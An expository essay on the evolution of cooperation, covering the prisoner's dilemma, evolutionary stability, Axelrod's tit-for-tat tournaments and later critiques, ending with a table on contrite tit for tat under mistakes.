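# The evolution of cooperation in repeated and noisy games: tit for tat, Harley's learning rules and Nowak's five rules

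## The prisoner's dilemma, repetition and evolutionary stability

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each one depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals, and economists and philosophers have since used it to study human customs. Its best-known problem is cooperation, in which one individual gives something up to help another. Cooperation occurs at every level of life, from the genes in a genome to the citizens of a state. It is a puzzle because an individual who accepts help and gives none benefits without giving anything up, so natural selection should favour such individuals until no helpers remain. Much of the theory is based on a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, and on what changes when the same two players meet again.

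### A single encounter

Historians usually credit the prisoner's dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

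Each player chooses to cooperate (stay silent) or to defect (confess), and there are four possible payoffs. A lone defector gets the temptation T, two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in their 1981 article, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, and most later writers kept them.

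A simpler version, the donation game, has only two parameters. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, while a defector does neither. In the Stanford entry's example, Bill owns a blue cap but would prefer Rose's red one, and Rose would prefer Bill's blue one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, giving has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3.

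| Outcome for a player | Payoff | Axelrod's values | Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | T | 5 | b = 3 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | R | 3 | b − c = 2 |
| Defects against a defector | P | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | S | 0 | −c = −1 |

With Axelrod's values, a defector scores 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against another defector. In the donation game the gain from defecting is c in both cases, which makes the algebra easier. Many authors add the condition that R exceed the average of T and S, which holds in both games. When play repeats, this condition ensures that two players do better by cooperating throughout than by taking turns exploiting each other.

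### Why defectors displace cooperators

Now put the donation game into a population of N individuals, i of whom cooperate. Suppose the population is well mixed, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator has i − 1 other cooperators to receive help from, and a defector has all i of them. Average payoffs per encounter are therefore

- for a cooperator, b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
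- for a defector, bi/(N − 1)

A defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1), whatever the value of i. In a population of 101 with b = 3 and c = 1, a single defector among 100 cooperators averages 3, while the cooperators average 1.97. When only 51 cooperators remain, they average 0.5 and the defectors 1.53. Because defectors do better in every mixture, the cooperators' share shrinks until none are left.

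The average fitness of the whole population is (b − c)i/N. It is 2 when everybody cooperates, about 1.01 when 51 do, and 0 when nobody does, so selection lowers average fitness at every step. Selection tends to raise average fitness when each trait's fitness is a fixed number, but here a defector's fitness depends on how many cooperators there are to exploit, and its success reduces their number.

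Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, allow strategies to spread by learning, by copying, by inheritance "or even by infection", so "fitness" need not mean number of offspring. If strategies are inherited, a payoff of 3 represents a certain number of extra descendants above some baseline. If they spread culturally, the payoff measures success that leads other people to imitate the behaviour. The calculation above is the same in both cases, provided that strategies with higher payoffs spread faster. However, Hofbauer and Sigmund warn that the course of evolution depends on how strategies spread and on who meets whom, so results from one model of imitation may not carry over to another.

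The standard model of the process is the replicator dynamics, which applies to a population large enough for chance to be negligible. Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population average. With two strategies, and with x as the share of the first, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first − payoff of the second).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when either type is absent, since a type with no members cannot reproduce. In the donation game the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is −c, so with c = 1 the equation is dx/dt = −x(1 − x). If cooperators start at 90% of the population, their share falls to 50% after 2.2 units of time and to 1% after 6.8, and the average payoff drops from 1.8 to 1 and then to 0.02. Defectors also take over with Axelrod's values, but the payoff difference is −(1 + x), so defectors' advantage is greatest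 when cooperators are common.

### Which strategies are stable?

Following a population through time is often laborious, so much of the theory deals with the narrower question of whether a new strategy can spread when everyone already uses another.

A similar concept in classical game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection gets 5 instead of 3. The concept does not require clever players. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, points out that John Nash had already sketched a "mass action" reading in his thesis, in which large populations reach equilibrium by accumulating experience,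 with no one understanding the whole game. That part of the thesis went unpublished for decades.

A Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition for evolutionary stability, though, because it allows another strategy to do equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows this with a game of two strategies, A and B. Two A-players who meet get 2 each, and every other pairing yields 1 each. If everybody plays B, a player who switches to A still gets 1, so universal B is a Nash equilibrium. But nothing selects against a mutant that plays A. Its descendants may become more or less numerous by luck alone, which biologists call neutral drift. Once two A-players meet, each earns 2, more than any B-player, and selection then carries A to dominance.

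The British biologist John Maynard Smith found the definition that closes this gap. According to Sigmund, it grew out of a manuscript by George Price, an American working outside the usual academic channels, on why animals often settle fights by ritual rather than injury. Maynard Smith reviewed the manuscript for *Nature*, judged it far too long, and then worked out a formal theory during three months in Chicago. They published together in 1973.

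Write E(A, B) for the payoff to a player of A who meets a player of B. A strategy A is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy B one of the following holds:

1. E(A, A) > E(B, A), so that the mutant does worse against the common type than the common type does against itself; or
2. E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so that the two tie against the common type, but the common type does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

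The reason for this order becomes clear from a restatement by Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Suppose mutants make up a small fraction ε of the population. The common type's advantage over them is then

(1 − ε)[E(A, A) − E(B, A)] + ε[E(A, B) − E(B, B)].

While mutants are rare, almost every encounter is with the common type, so the first bracket determines the sign of the sum unless it is exactly zero. In that case, the rare encounters with mutants determine the sign. An ESS is a strategy for which this sum is positive whenever ε is small enough.

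Defection in the one-round prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, because against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0. In the game of A and B above, strategy B meets neither condition. It ties with the mutant on the first, and on the second it gets 1 while the mutant gets 2.

The second condition determines which strategy is stable in the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and Price analysed. Two animals contest a resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and a Dove retreats from any attack. Let the resource be worth 2 and an injury −4. Two Hawks then average −1 each, a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove, which gets 0, and two Doves share the resource and get 1 each. Suppose everyone in a population plays Hawk half the time and Dove the other half. Against such opponents, a pure Hawk, a pure Dove and the mixed strategy all average 0.5, so an individual loses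 nothing by departing from the mixed strategy while everyone else follows it. But the mixed strategy does better against a Hawk than another Hawk does (−0.5 rather than −1), and better against a Dove than another Dove does (1.5 rather than 1), so it is stable.

Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund also proved that the replicator dynamics return a population to an ESS after any small enough disturbance. Populations can also return to some states that are not ESSs. Some games, such as rock–paper–scissors, have no ESS. The only candidate in that game is to play each move a third of the time, but a mutant that always plays rock earns the same payoff as this strategy, both against the strategy and against other mutants.

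### Meeting again

So far the theory predicts that everyone will defect and that no small group of cooperators can invade. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) proposed how cooperation could nevertheless evolve between unrelated individuals. He starts from a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps. A rescuer who jumps in runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning, and the two survive or drown together. If this happens only once, the rescuer takes a risk and gains nothing. But if the roles are later reversed and the first man returns the favour, each faces a total chance of dying of about one-tenth, instead of the one-half chance he would face if neither helped.

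Reciprocity fails if the first recipient does not return the favour. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither helps the other, because the one who receives help first has no reason to repay it, and both lose their harvests. Trivers's answer was that a cheat may lose future help worth more than what it saves by not reciprocating, provided that the same individuals meet often enough over their lives. The question for game theory is whether selection can favour helping in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier moves.

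Whether repetition sustains cooperation depends on how the meetings end. Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nothing they do in the tenth can affect the future, so both should defect, as in a single encounter. The ninth round then can't influence the tenth, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* describes how selection can produce this unravelling without any reasoning by the players. Under Axelrod's values, two players who cooperate for as long as the other does earn 30 each over ten rounds. A mutant that defects in the last round earns 32 against them, and spreads. Once everyone defects in the last round, each player earns 28, and a mutant that starts defecting in the ninth earns 30. Each new mutant defects one round earlier, until all players defect throughout and earn 10 each.

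People may not follow the argument that far. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and they did not defect in every round. Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning back through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also recognized that the analysis changes if the players do not know when the game will end.

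Models of such a game usually use a continuation probability w. After each round, the same two players play another with probability w and otherwise never meet again. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), which is two when w = 0.5 and ten when w = 0.9. The expected number of rounds still to come is the same however long the pair has already played, so the players have no known last round from which to reason backwards.

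Nash's comments include a strategy that exploits this by cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting for ever. With w = 0.9 and Axelrod's values, two such players expect 30 each. A player who defects from the start against one of them gets 5 once and then 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, for a total of 14. In the donation game, the corresponding totals are 20 and 3. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation has become a Nash equilibrium. This holds only if the players expect enough rounds. With w = 0.2, a pair expects only 1.25 rounds, and defecting yields 5.25 against 3.75 for cooperating.

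Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when the game is repeated. Among players who always defect (the strategy ALLD), everyone expects 10 when w = 0.9, while a lone player of Nash's strategy expects 9 because it cooperates in the first round. It remains to explain how cooperators could begin to spread among defectors, and which rule for answering defection works best. The most famous candidate became tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

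Ties are a further difficulty, and they are common in repeated games. Among defectors, a player who would defect unless the other cooperated in the fifteenth round behaves exactly like everyone else, because nobody cooperates in that round. Ties also occur among cooperators. In a population that uses Nash's strategy, a mutant that always cooperates (ALLC) never meets a defection, so it behaves like everyone else and earns the same 30. Its numbers can then drift upwards, and a defector who meets one of these mutants collects the temptation payoff in every round, because ALLC never punishes.

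## Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

No rule for answering defection is best against every opponent. Always defecting is the best reply to ALLD, but not to Nash's unforgiving strategy if w is high enough. In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs for playing it, to see which rules would do well against the others.

### Two tournaments

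Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperates with probability one half. The program with the highest average score over all its games won. With Axelrod's payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. Axelrod's 1984 book, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, reports that tit for tat (TFT) won with an average of 504 points. TFT was the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto.

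The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a rule that is never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. Since nice programs got about 600 against each other, their order depended on how they did against the rest, and especially against a program called Downing. It estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, and then chose whatever should pay best. But it started from the assumption that opponents were unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies soon taught it that defection did not pay. The full table of scores, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint, shows how much this mattered: tit for tat got 597 points against Downing, while six of the other seven nice programs got between 158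 and 309. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.)

Another entry, Joss, played tit for tat but defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, Joss first defected unprovoked in round six. Tit for tat defected in round seven, Joss replied in round eight, and the two kept alternating defections. Joss defected unprovoked again in round 25, which set off a second alternating series, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, when each could have scored 600 if both had always cooperated.

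Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. Tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have averaged 532 points and won. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

For a second tournament, Axelrod sent out this analysis and asked for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and RANDOM brought the total to 63. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so w was 0.99654. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, ranging from 63 to 308 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

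Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, and it won again, averaging 434.7 points a game to the runner-up's 433.9. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. Tit for two tats, which Maynard Smith entered, came 24th. Some contestants had learned from the first tournament to expect many forgiving programs and had set out to exploit them. One of their programs, Tester, defected in the first round and switched to tit for tat if its opponent ever retaliated. Otherwise it soon began to defect in every other round. Because Tester never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never punished it. Tester came only 46th, because many other programs did retaliate.

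Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It is provocable, meaning that it answers a defection with one of its own, which makes exploiting it unprofitable. It is forgiving, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It is also clear, so an opponent that adapts can work out that cooperating earns a higher score.

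Axelrod then ran an "ecological" simulation in which successful programs became more common. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score against the current mixture. This is a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. The simulation introduced no new programs. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As these disappeared, it declined, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. By then tit for tat was the most common program and was growing faster than any other.

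### When can tit for tat resist invasion?

The tournaments did not show what would happen if everybody came to use tit for tat. To find out, Axelrod used a condition called collective stability. A strategy is collectively stable if no mutant scores more against it than the strategy scores against itself, which means that two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium.

Tit for tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last move, which simplifies the search for the best reply. If a move is best when tit for tat is about to cooperate, it is best every time tit for tat is about to cooperate, and the same is true when tit for tat is about to defect. Suppose that tit for tat is about to cooperate. If cooperating is the best reply, the opponent should cooperate for ever. If defecting is best, tit for tat will defect in the next round, and the opponent must then choose between defecting again,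 which leads to permanent defection, and cooperating, which leads to an endless alternation of defection and cooperation. These are the only two patterns that need to be compared with permanent cooperation.

Two players of tit for tat expect R in every round, or R/(1 − w) in total. ALLD gets T in the first round and P afterwards, so it does no better than tit for tat when

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

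A player who alternates gets T, then S, then T again. The sum of these payoffs is (T + wS)/(1 − w²), so alternating does no better when

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat is collectively stable when w meets both conditions. With Axelrod's payoffs, w must be at least 1/2 to resist ALLD and at least 2/3 to resist alternation. Both conditions therefore hold when w is at least 2/3, which means that games last at least three rounds on average. The table gives the expected totals against tit for tat.

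| w | Tit for tat | Alternating, defecting first | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |

At w = 0.6 a population playing tit for tat can keep out ALLD but not a player who alternates.

In the donation game both thresholds equal c/b. A defection against tit for tat saves the cost c now and loses the benefit b in the next round, if there is one. Defecting is therefore unprofitable when wb is at least c, whatever the player does later. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must be at least 1/3, which corresponds to an average game length of one and a half rounds.

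Under these conditions, a strategy that ties with tit for tat, such as ALLC, can still drift into the population. The calculation therefore proves something weaker than evolutionary stability, although Axelrod and Hamilton described tit for tat as evolutionarily stable.

Axelrod and Hamilton applied the theory to organisms with no foresight, including bacteria. Reciprocity requires that a defector is likely to meet its victim again and that the victim can direct its response at the right individual. An animal that can't recognize individuals can meet the second requirement by staying with a single partner, as a hermit crab does with its sea anemone, or by meeting its partner at a fixed place, as small reef fish do when they clean parasites off larger fish. The theory also predicts that cooperation should fail when w falls. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that this might be why some normally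 harmless gut bacteria contribute to dangerous infections after the gut is perforated. The host may not live much longer, so the bacteria have less to lose by harming it. This was a conjecture, and they had no measurements of the payoffs.

### How reciprocity can start among defectors

ALLD is collectively stable for every value of w. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, a lone player of tit for tat among defectors expects a total payoff of 9, while the defectors expect 10. A lone player of Nash's strategy also expects 9. Reciprocity therefore cannot spread from a single mutant.

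Axelrod and Hamilton's answer was that the first reciprocators might arrive in a cluster and meet each other more often than chance would dictate. Let p be the share of a reciprocator's meetings that are with other reciprocators. These meetings are worth 30 each, and meetings with defectors are worth 9. If the cluster is a tiny part of the whole population, defectors almost never meet it and still average 10. Reciprocators therefore do better when

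30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

Reciprocators can spread among defectors if just under 5% of their meetings are with each other. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 gives the same figure, since a reciprocator totals 20 against another reciprocator and −1 against a defector, while defectors total 0 against each other. In longer games, reciprocators need fewer such meetings, because a reciprocator loses only the first round to a defector but gains in every round with another reciprocator. At the second tournament's value of w, they need about one meeting in 580. At w = 0.5, when games last two rounds on average, they need more than one in five.

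Once the cluster has grown large enough, reciprocators no longer need to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Let q be the share of reciprocators in a population that mixes at random. Defectors now meet some reciprocators too, and get 14 from each of them, so reciprocators do better when 30q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q), or q > 1/17. They therefore need clustering to spread only while they make up less than about 6% of the population.

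Family ties are one likely source of clusters, because relatives often live near each other. A gene for helping can also spread if the recipients are likely to carry it, so cooperation might begin among close relatives and only later come to depend on whether the partner reciprocates.

Once tit for tat is established, defectors cannot invade it by arriving in a cluster. When w = 0.9, a defector scores 10 against another defector and 14 against a tit for tat player, so its average is always below the 30 that tit for tat players score with each other. Axelrod proved that any nice strategy that can resist single mutants can also resist clusters of them. Clusters of reciprocators can invade a population of defectors but not the reverse, an asymmetry that Axelrod and Hamilton compared to a ratchet.

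### How much do the tournaments prove?

The stability and cluster calculations do not depend on the tournament results. The tournaments added evidence that tit for tat does well in a mixed population, though critics have questioned how widely that evidence applies.

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a game. It has never defected more often than the other player, so the best it can do is draw. Rapoport and colleagues point out that it had no wins in the first tournament and would have ranked last under the rules of most sports. But natural selection rewards a high total score rather than a high share of victories. ALLD never loses a game, yet two ALLD players earn far less than two tit for tat players. As Axelrod had already noted, counting wins changes the problem, because a player who cares only about finishing ahead is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

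Rapoport and colleagues also divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for every possible division. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi, originally second, won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%. This is good evidence that niceness mattered more than the exact rule, but weaker evidence against tit for tat, because finals among nice programs were decided by a few points. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 600 against tit for tat, which got 595. These scores would result if Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defected in the last two of 200 rounds, which it could not have planned to do in a game of unknown length.

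Rapoport and colleagues' objection about payoffs is harder to answer. Both tournaments used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Axelrod gave no reason to expect the same winner with other values. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

The economist Ken Binmore attacked the wider claims made for tit for tat in a review of Axelrod's 1997 book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. Game theorists had known since the early 1950s that cooperation can be an equilibrium of an indefinitely repeated game. This result, the folk theorem, also shows that such games have a vast number of other equilibria. Binmore credited Axelrod with turning attention to how evolution selects among them, but denied that it generally selects tit for tat.

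Much of Binmore's case rests on Linster's reruns of the ecological simulation. When Linster started with the original mixture of 63 programs, several survived together, and tit for tat, the most common, had only a little more than a sixth of the population. When he varied the starting proportions systematically, tit for tat was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. Linster also ran the simulation with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. From many starting points, Nash's unforgiving strategy, usually called Grim, took more than half of the population.

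In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) replied that Grim had done badly against programs written by people. It came 52nd of 62 in the second tournament, the worst result of any nice entry, because it never cooperated again with programs that tried an occasional defection. In Linster's population, Grim could exploit simple strategies that kept cooperating however often it defected. This explains the difference, but in making the argument Axelrod also concedes Binmore's main point. A strategy's success depends on the population it enters, and neither 63 volunteers' programs nor the full set of two-state machines is a representative sample of what evolution would produce.

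Binmore also cites long simulations by Probst in which new strategies kept appearing. Tit for tat and similar strategies did well at first but eventually gave way to "mean machines". These begin by defecting, to find out whether the opponent can be exploited, and cooperate only if it cannot. Two mean machines end up cooperating with each other. Probst's result counts against the claim that evolution favours niceness, but it is consistent with cooperation backed by retaliation.

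The political scientist Eckhart Arnold makes a more general complaint in *Explaining Altruism* (2008). He argues that Axelrod's success encouraged others to alter the model a little and publish whatever new result followed, yet biologists and social scientists could apply hardly any of these simulations to actual cases. *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (2013) adds that such work can at best prove that something is possible, and cannot support general conclusions about the world. Axelrod has similarly described simulation as a way of doing thought experiments whose results prove that an outcome can follow from given assumptions.

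Other philosophers think Arnold goes too far. Zollman, in a review of *Explaining Altruism*, found Arnold's arguments too weak to support such strong claims, and Fields, in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, denies that these models lack empirical support. But Arnold's objection seems right about the tournaments. Their entrants were people trying to win a competition, so the results don't show how often animals meet, what they gain from helping, or which strategies arise by mutation.

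Researchers can now check how much of tit for tat's success was luck. No copy of the first tournament's programs survives, and an attempt to recreate that tournament, described on the blog Un peu de math, produced a different winner, also a largely cooperative rule. The second tournament's programs do survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran it 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices and Axelrod had played the tournament only once. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, originally third, won 31%. It resembles tit for tat but can break out of mutual retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or very uncooperative.

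Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern library of 209. Tit for tat still won 85% of the time when one of these was added and 75% when four were added. It lost its lead when the newcomers outnumbered the original entries. In a tournament of all 272 strategies, those that computers had developed by trial and error took most of the top places, and Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place. The original field had been unusually favorable to tit for tat. Its programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, compared with 63% in the 272-strategy tournament, and many contestants had designed their entries with the first tournament's winner in mind. Tit for tat also does worse when players sometimes make a move by mistake.

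Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of different kinds and found none that did well in all of them. Their findings contradict two of Axelrod's four pieces of advice. He had told players not to envy an opponent's score and not to be too clever, but the most successful strategies in the newer tournaments were slightly envious and often complicated. They also adjusted to how cooperative the rest of the field was. Axelrod's other two pieces of advice hold up better. It still pays to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and it pays not to defect first when games are long or free of mistakes.

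## Is any reciprocal strategy evolutionarily stable?

Axelrod and Hamilton called tit for tat evolutionarily stable, and some popular writers went further. Watson wrote in *Dark Nature* (1995), as quoted by Binmore, that as far as anyone knows only this strategy "is stable and resists all invasions". The claim is false by Maynard Smith's definition, but researchers still disagree about how much this matters in real populations.

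### From tit for tat to defection

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the expected totals are as follows.

| Player's strategy | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| ALLD | 3 | 30 | 0 |

No strategy earns more than 20 against TFT, so two TFT players are in a Nash equilibrium. But ALLC also earns 20 against TFT, so TFT is an ESS only if it does better against ALLC than ALLC does against itself. Both get 20, so TFT is not an ESS. As long as nobody defects, selection favors neither strategy, and ALLC's share rises and falls by neutral drift.

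Let x be the share of TFT, with ALLC making up the rest. A rare defector averages 3x + 30(1 − x), while everyone else gets 20, so defectors spread when x is below 10/27, or about 37%. In general, they spread when x is below c/(wb). With the same payoffs per round, defectors spread even in very long games if less than a third of the population would retaliate.

This spread need not be permanent. Defectors take much more from ALLC players than from TFT players, so ALLC declines fastest, and the defectors then have few players left to exploit. If x is the share of TFT and z is the share of defectors, TFT's average payoff exceeds the population average by z(18x − 1). TFT therefore grows whenever defectors are present and x is above 1/18, or 5.6%. If a few defectors enter a population with 20% TFT and 80% ALLC, under the replicator dynamics they rise to about 30% and then disappear, leaving TFT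 at about 69%. If TFT starts below 1/18, the defectors take over permanently.

Cooperation can collapse permanently in a large population only if drift brings TFT close to extinction. Occasional defectors make this less likely because each one reduces the payoffs of ALLC players more than those of TFT players, which lowers ALLC's share again. Collapse is more likely in a small population, where drift is faster and chance can eliminate the last TFT players during an outbreak of defection.

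In a two-page commentary in 1984, the economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein wrote about "gaps" in the logic of tit for tat and criticized Harley's theory of learning. Later papers cite the commentary for two different points. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) credits it with the result that no strategy in the repeated game is an ESS. The earlier *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) credits it with that result only for pure strategies, which never choose a move at random. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) cites it in connection with mistakes. If players sometimes make a move they did not intend, any finite sequence of moves can occur, and ties like the one between TFT and ALLC may disappear.

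### Two mutants at once

Every pure strategy has the same weakness as TFT. Its first move is fixed, so two players who use it never see each other open with the opposite move. A mutant that differs only in its response to that opening behaves exactly like the common type, and earns the same payoff as the common type against either of them. So no pure strategy meets Maynard Smith's definition. However, such a mutant might drift up and down in frequency indefinitely without doing any harm.

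Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this fact casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Their argument uses a pair of mutants. Against TFT, one of the pair is tit for two tats, which forgives a single defection. The other is suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. With the same payoffs as before, the totals are

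| Player's strategy | Against TFT | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Tit for two tats | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Suspicious TFT | 11.1 | 21 | 0 |

TFT retaliates against the suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting. Tit for two tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round on. TFT and tit for two tats score the same in every other pairing, so tit for two tats does better than TFT as long as any suspicious players are present.

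A similar pair of mutants exists for any pure strategy A. If A's partner opens with the move that A would not have made, A's reply in the second round is fixed. The first mutant, B, behaves like A except after this opening, when it makes the opposite reply and cooperates from the third round on. The second mutant makes the unexpected opening, then cooperates from the third round on if it gets B's reply and defects from then on if it gets A's.

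Against this second mutant, B loses at most c in the second round compared with A. From the third round on, B earns b − c per round and A earns at most 0. After weighting each round by the chance that it happens, B does better if

w²(b − c)/(1 − w) > wc, which simplifies to w > c/b.

This is the same threshold above which TFT can resist defectors. So when future meetings are likely enough to make reciprocity worthwhile, for every pure strategy there is a pair of mutants that can undermine it.

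Farrell and Ware (1989), in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, extended the result to populations that contain a finite mixture of pure strategies. A mixture of ten strategies can produce at most a hundred courses of play, while the number of possible histories quadruples with every round. Some histories therefore never occur, and mutants can differ in how they would respond to them. Lorberbaum (1994), in *No Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended the result further, without the restriction to finite mixtures.

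The proofs are sound, but the selection they rely on may be very weak. If 1% of the population plays suspicious tit for tat, tit for two tats scores only 0.08 more than TFT, out of a total of about 20. Suspicious players also do badly among TFT players, so selection removes them unless mutation keeps supplying more. *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* (André, 2023) makes this objection to the whole line of work. When selection acts through meetings between rare mutants, its strength is proportional to how common the mutants are, so it can affect the outcome only when all other forces are very weak.

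### How mistakes can restore stability

All of these results depend on situations that never arise when everyone plays the common strategy perfectly. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the absence of an ESS may be a technicality that follows from assuming players who are too perfect. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, had already shown that when there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the only best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. A mutant that responds differently to some sequence will eventually encounter it and get a lower payoff as a result.

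ALLD passes this test because it will defect in every future round, whatever has happened so far. A player who cooperates with it therefore loses c and gets nothing in return. The mutants that tied with ALLD before, such as suspicious tit for tat, now lose a little each time a mistaken act of cooperation leads them to cooperate.

TFT is not evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one TFT player has just cooperated and the other has defected by mistake. The second player will cooperate next, copying the first. If the first player retaliates, as TFT prescribes, the two take turns defecting, and the first player's expected payoff from then on is 11.1. If the first player cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating, and that payoff is 20. Forgiving gives a higher payoff whenever w exceeds c/b. But TFT can resist defectors only if w is at least c/b, so no value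 of w makes TFT the strictly best reply both at the start of a game and after a mistake. With mistakes, ALLC also does better than TFT among TFT players, whereas the two tie when nobody makes mistakes.

Boyd found that a modified version of tit for tat does pass. Contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is at fault and accepts punishment for its own mistaken defection. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a way to check such a rule, which they take from the economist Robert Sugden. Start from each situation that a mistake could produce, assume that no more mistakes follow, and compare the rule's move with the alternative. For contrite tit for tat in the donation game, this gives

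| Who is at fault | Prescribed move | Expected total | Total after making the other move once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player, or both | Cooperate | 20 | 18.3 |
| The player who is choosing | Cooperate | 17 | 15.3 |
| The other player | Defect | 21 | 20 |

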